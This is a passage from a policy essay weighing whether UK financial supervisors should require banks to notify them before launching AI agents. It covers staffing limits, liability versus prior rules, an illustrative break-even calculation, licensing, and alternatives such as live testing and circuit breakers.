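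The FCA oversees roughly 40,000 firms. Suppose an official needs 20 hours to read a notice, ask questions and check the answers, and works 1,500 hours a year. If 58% of firms filed one notice a year, the FCA would need about 310 officials to handle them. If 2% did, it would need 11. (Neither survey represents the many small brokers and advisers among those firms, so these figures only show the scale.)

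The FCA has about 5,000 staff and could spare 11 people, but it might struggle to find 11 who can tell a good test of an agent from a poor one. S&P Global's *Closing the gap*, which drew on confidential interviews with officials at six supervisory authorities, found shortages of talent and data as well as institutional bottlenecks. An IOSCO review found that some regulators lacked the organisation and technical skills to monitor their own markets effectively.

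UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response from the British banking lobby to the DRCF, says that approval for some uses of AI has already taken longer than the risk seemed to justify, including 18 months in one case. UK Finance did not know why, but suspected a lack of staff and skills as well as excessive caution. Other members had better experiences, so the 18-month case may not be typical.

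Supervisors are starting to use AI to read what firms send them. France's securities regulator uses it to automate the analysis of regulatory documents, according to AMF (2026). In April 2026, PYMNTS's *CFTC Deploys AI Tools to Modernize Market Surveillance* reported that America's CFTC plans to use AI to review registration applications and monitor trading. The CFTC has cut its workforce by over 20%, and the tools would help it find incomplete applications, according to Miller's *CFTC Leverages AI to Enhance Cryptocurrency Regulation and Market Surveillance* (2026).

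Checking notices with fixed fields for gaps is a modest but suitable use of AI. Software could flag every firm that left its total limit blank and every agent whose limit is more than ten times what it needed on its busiest simulated day. It could also list the banks that share a model. These checks depend on firms entering comparable data. XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026) reports that the 49 authorities IOSCO asked about what makes such technology possible pointed to access to data, and that almost 60% of the smaller regulators singled it out.

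Mills would go further and let the FCA's agents triage filings, test firms' evidence against the regulator's expectations and draft requests for more information. People would still make the decisions, but an official who approves 300 machine-drafted replies a day is not really deciding anything. Firms will also use AI to write their notices, and may learn which phrases get past the software. Officials would need to read a random selection of notices in full, including ones the software had rated harmless.

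### Rules before harm or liability afterwards

Even a supervisor with plenty of skilled staff might do better to let firms launch agents freely and make them pay for any harm. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to take care, and nobody has to inspect it first. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that whether liability or regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, how likely it is to escape a claim, and what each approach costs to run.

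Knowledge and running costs mostly favour liability over notices for AI agents. A bank knows far more than an official about its customers and software. Courts act only when something goes wrong, while a supervisor also has to read notices about harmless agents. But the bank knows less about a model it rents, or about how many other banks use the same one.

The other two considerations favour rules in advance. A large bank can refund £20 million, but a start-up with £2 million cannot, so the start-up has less reason to worry about the other £18 million. A firm whose agent costs each customer £3.50 a year in lost interest will probably never face a claim. If hundreds of agents cause a crash together, investors may not be able to show whose agent caused their losses.

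Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson added another reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Under negligence law, a firm pays only if it took less care than a court requires, but it often cannot tell in advance how much that is. Some firms then take too little care and others too much. They showed that a minimum safety standard can correct for too little care. If firms are also liable for harm, the standard should be lower than it would be alone, because liability already gives them some reason to be careful.

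UK Finance calls liability one of the areas most in need of clarity, partly because one agent's mistake can spread through a chain of others and make the original fault hard to find. This uncertainty weakens the case for relying on liability alone, although UK Finance opposes new rules.

The 1990 result supports a duty to notify only indirectly, because such a duty is not a safety standard. Notices would give officials some of the firm's knowledge, and the officials' replies could gradually show firms what counts as careful. For example, the FCA could announce that it had asked every bank without a total limit to set one.

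### When would a notice pay for itself?

A simple calculation can show what the answer depends on. All the numbers here are invented. The expected benefit of one notice is p × d × a × H:

- p is the share of deployments that are dangerous, meaning that they will cause serious harm unless someone intervenes.
- d is the chance that officials spot a dangerous one from its notice, here 0.3.
- a is the chance that acting then prevents the harm. It is 0.5 under a standstill and 0.2 under notify and proceed, because the agent may do the damage before anyone stops it.
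- H is the harm, here £20 million, or £100 for each of the cash agent's 200,000 customers.

Filing and reading a notice costs £12,000, which would cover 100 hours of the firm's time and 20 hours of an official's at £100 an hour. A standstill adds £40,000 in delay costs.

| Share of deployments that are dangerous | Net benefit per notice, notify and proceed | Net benefit per notice, standstill | Best choice |
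|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −£6,000 | −£37,000 | No notice |
| 1% | £0 | −£22,000 | Notify and proceed breaks even |
| 2% | £12,000 | £8,000 | Notify and proceed |
| 3% | £24,000 | £38,000 | Standstill |
| 5% | £48,000 | £98,000 | Standstill |

Below 1%, neither regime is worth its cost. From 1% to about 2.2%, notify and proceed is the best option, and above that, a standstill is best. The second table shows how these two boundaries move when one assumption changes.

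| Assumption | Notify and proceed pays above | Standstill is best above |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1% | 2.2% |
| Officials spot 10% of dangerous agents | 3% | 6.7% |
| Officials spot 60% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Harm is £2 million | 10% | 22% |
| Harm is £200 million | 0.1% | 0.22% |

Doubling the officials' skill halves both boundaries, as does doubling the harm at stake. But a supervisor will find it easier to choose agents with ten times the potential harm than to make its staff ten times better at spotting danger. This supports basing the duty to notify on how much an agent can do before a person must step in.

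The choice between the two regimes depends more on delay and on how easily the agent can be stopped. If delay cost less than £18,000, a standstill would be better than notify and proceed whenever either was worthwhile. If the £40,000 is the cost of a 30-day wait, a ten-day wait would cost about £13,000, which is low enough if officials could do as good a job in that time. But a good kill switch might raise the chance of preventing harm after launch from 0.2 to 0.4, and a standstill would then be best only if more than 6.7% of deployments were dangerous.

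False alarms would make both regimes less attractive. If officials wrongly challenged 5% of safe agents and each challenge cost the firm £100,000, notify and proceed would break even at about 1.4% instead of 1%. The calculation also leaves out some benefits. Firms might fix an agent while preparing its notice, and supervisors could learn which models many banks share.

Nobody knows the value of p, but 1% is probably too high today. If firms filed 800 notices a year and 1% of the agents were dangerous, eight would each cause £20 million of harm without intervention. Notices would prevent about one such accident every two years, at a cost of £9.6 million a year. Public records show far fewer than eight such accidents a year in Britain, although few firms yet let agents move money on their own. A duty covering every agent would therefore probably cost more today than it saved. A duty limited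 to agents that could cause £200 million of harm would pay for itself if one in a thousand of them was dangerous.

### Objections from firms and regulators

The FCA has long held that existing rules are enough. Its chief data officer said firms could develop AI services "without new rules from us" (Rusu, 2025, *Using AI and technology to deliver FCA strategic priorities*). But it reserved the right to update its rules (Financial Planning Today, *No AI related rules to come from FCA*). UK Finance, which represents 300 firms, asked regulators not to rush out even guidance on agents and preferred workshops and sandboxes. It reported that the spread of generative AI had already greatly increased the workload of bank teams that check models.

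These are good reasons not to write a second rulebook for agents, but they do not show how supervisors would learn which agents exist. American officials kept their powers over small mergers but rarely used them once companies stopped reporting such deals. UK Finance also warns of "agent sprawling", in which a firm struggles to keep track of the number and scope of its own agents. A bank without a reliable list of its agents cannot give one to the FCA, and a duty to notify would give the bank a reason to make one.

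Notices can also give false comfort. Customers may think the supervisor has approved an agent because the bank filed a form, and banks may relax if officials raise no concerns. Mills found that about 26% of British adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, while few realise that formal routes to compensation will not apply. A supervisor could ban misleading claims, as American device law does, and state that a bank cannot use the supervisor's silence as a defence if its agent causes harm. The pressure on officials would be harder to remove. After an accident, journalists would ask why the FCA had done nothing with the notice, and officials who fear that question may hold up harmless agents.

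Firms might also worry about leaks. Rivals could learn their plans, and criminals could learn an agent's limits and how long staff need to stop it. In April 2025 the OCC, one of the American bank regulators, disclosed that intruders had read officials' emails, including sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and BNY then sent the OCC less information electronically. A two-page notice without source code, instructions or logs contains less to steal, but a central list of every bank's kill switch would still be an attractive target. The supervisor could keep the fields on limits and kill switches separate from the list of models, because more officials would need to use that list.

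A notice would cost small firms more per customer. If it takes £10,000 of a firm's time, that is 5p per customer for a firm with 200,000 customers and £5 for a firm with 2,000. A threshold based on the agent's limits would exempt many small launches. Firms that buy the same finished agent could also reuse the supplier's description of the model, adding only their own limits, tests and contacts. A 30-day wait would still be a bigger problem for a start-up with six months of cash left than for a bank.

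The hardest objection to answer is that the duty would not cover unregulated agents. UK Finance complains that AI models outside the FCA's rules can already give customers detailed financial advice. A new duty on banks alone would widen this regulatory gap and might encourage customers to use agents that nobody supervises. The gap may narrow without new legislation, because existing rules could already cover some technology companies' agents, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

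For other agents, reform could be slow. Rathi recalled that "buy now, pay later" loans took about six years to come under FCA rules, though the FCA intervened sooner. Mills suggested that the FCA ask for direct power to designate activities instead of relying on the Treasury.

### The case for a licence

Other critics think a notice is too weak. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that high-risk AI should be unlawful by default until its developer justifies it. A licence requires the developer, which knows the system best, to prove that it is safe. It also helps officials who suspect that an agent is dangerous but cannot yet prove it.

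The break-even calculation can include a licence, again with invented numbers. Suppose a licensing process identifies 60% of dangerous agents, prevents the harm in 90% of those cases, and costs £300,000 in preparation, review and delay. With £20 million at stake, a licence would be better than a standstill if more than about 3.2% of deployments were dangerous. With £200 million at stake, the threshold falls to about 0.32%.

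If the bank needed a fresh approval for each of six model updates a year, at £100,000 each, the boundary for the £20 million agent would rise from 3.2% to about 11%. A licence that let firms make changes agreed in advance would avoid much of this cost, but it would need officials who could judge the evidence, and supervisors already find such people hard to recruit.

Under the OECD's test of significant and irreversible harm, the case for a licence is strong for an agent that prescribes blood thinners. It is much weaker for the cash agent, because the bank can refund most mistakes and already holds a licence that its supervisors can restrict.

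### What other tools would reveal

A supervisor could learn about agents in other ways, and some would give it better information than a notice would.

| Tool | Which agents it covers | What officials learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Those above the threshold | Limits, model, tests and who can stop the agent | How it behaves with real customers |
| Supervised live testing | A few volunteers' agents | Behaviour with real customers | Firms that do not volunteer |
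| Sandbox | Early experiments | What firms may launch next | Agents already in use |
| Survey | Those of firms that reply | Broad trends | Details of a particular agent |
| Incident report | Those that fail visibly | What went wrong | Slow harm, and agents that have not failed yet |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Any that trade in the market | That prices have moved sharply | Which agents moved them |

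Live testing gives supervisors the most information. The FCA says its scheme lets the regulator and firms see how a system behaves "in practice and not just in theory". It says the first group's projects included tools to help consumers make better spending and saving decisions, which are similar to the cash agent. In a live test, officials could see what such a tool does when a salary arrives late, while a notice would contain only the bank's own account of its tests.

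But the scheme is small, with two planned groups of about five to ten firms each, the first starting in October 2025. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* notes that firms have to compete for places. The FCA was due to publish its findings by the end of 2026, according to RegTech Analyst's *How the FCA’s 2026 rules affect AI and communications*. Those findings could show which questions belong in a notice, and notices could help the FCA choose which firms to invite next.

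Surveys reach more firms but can miss the ones that matter most. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports 728 responses from firms, 44% of them from Portugal (184) and Malta (135). Germany, which had accounted for about a third of algorithmic trading notices in ESMA's earlier count, was not among the six countries with the most responses. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes that the survey was voluntary and did not necessarily represent all EU securities firms. A duty to notify would at least give firms in every country the same reason to answer.

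Circuit breakers work whether people, old software or AI agents are selling, so they require no information about agents. American exchanges normally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. They did so four times in March 2020. The same rule would not have stopped trading during the Nordic flash crash, however, because the European index fell only about 4%.

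A badly designed circuit breaker can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed, and officials suspended the rule after it had ended trading early twice in four days. AI agents that know the thresholds could sell even faster. A breaker triggered by share prices also would not stop agents from emptying bank accounts, because withdrawals don't necessarily lower any share price.
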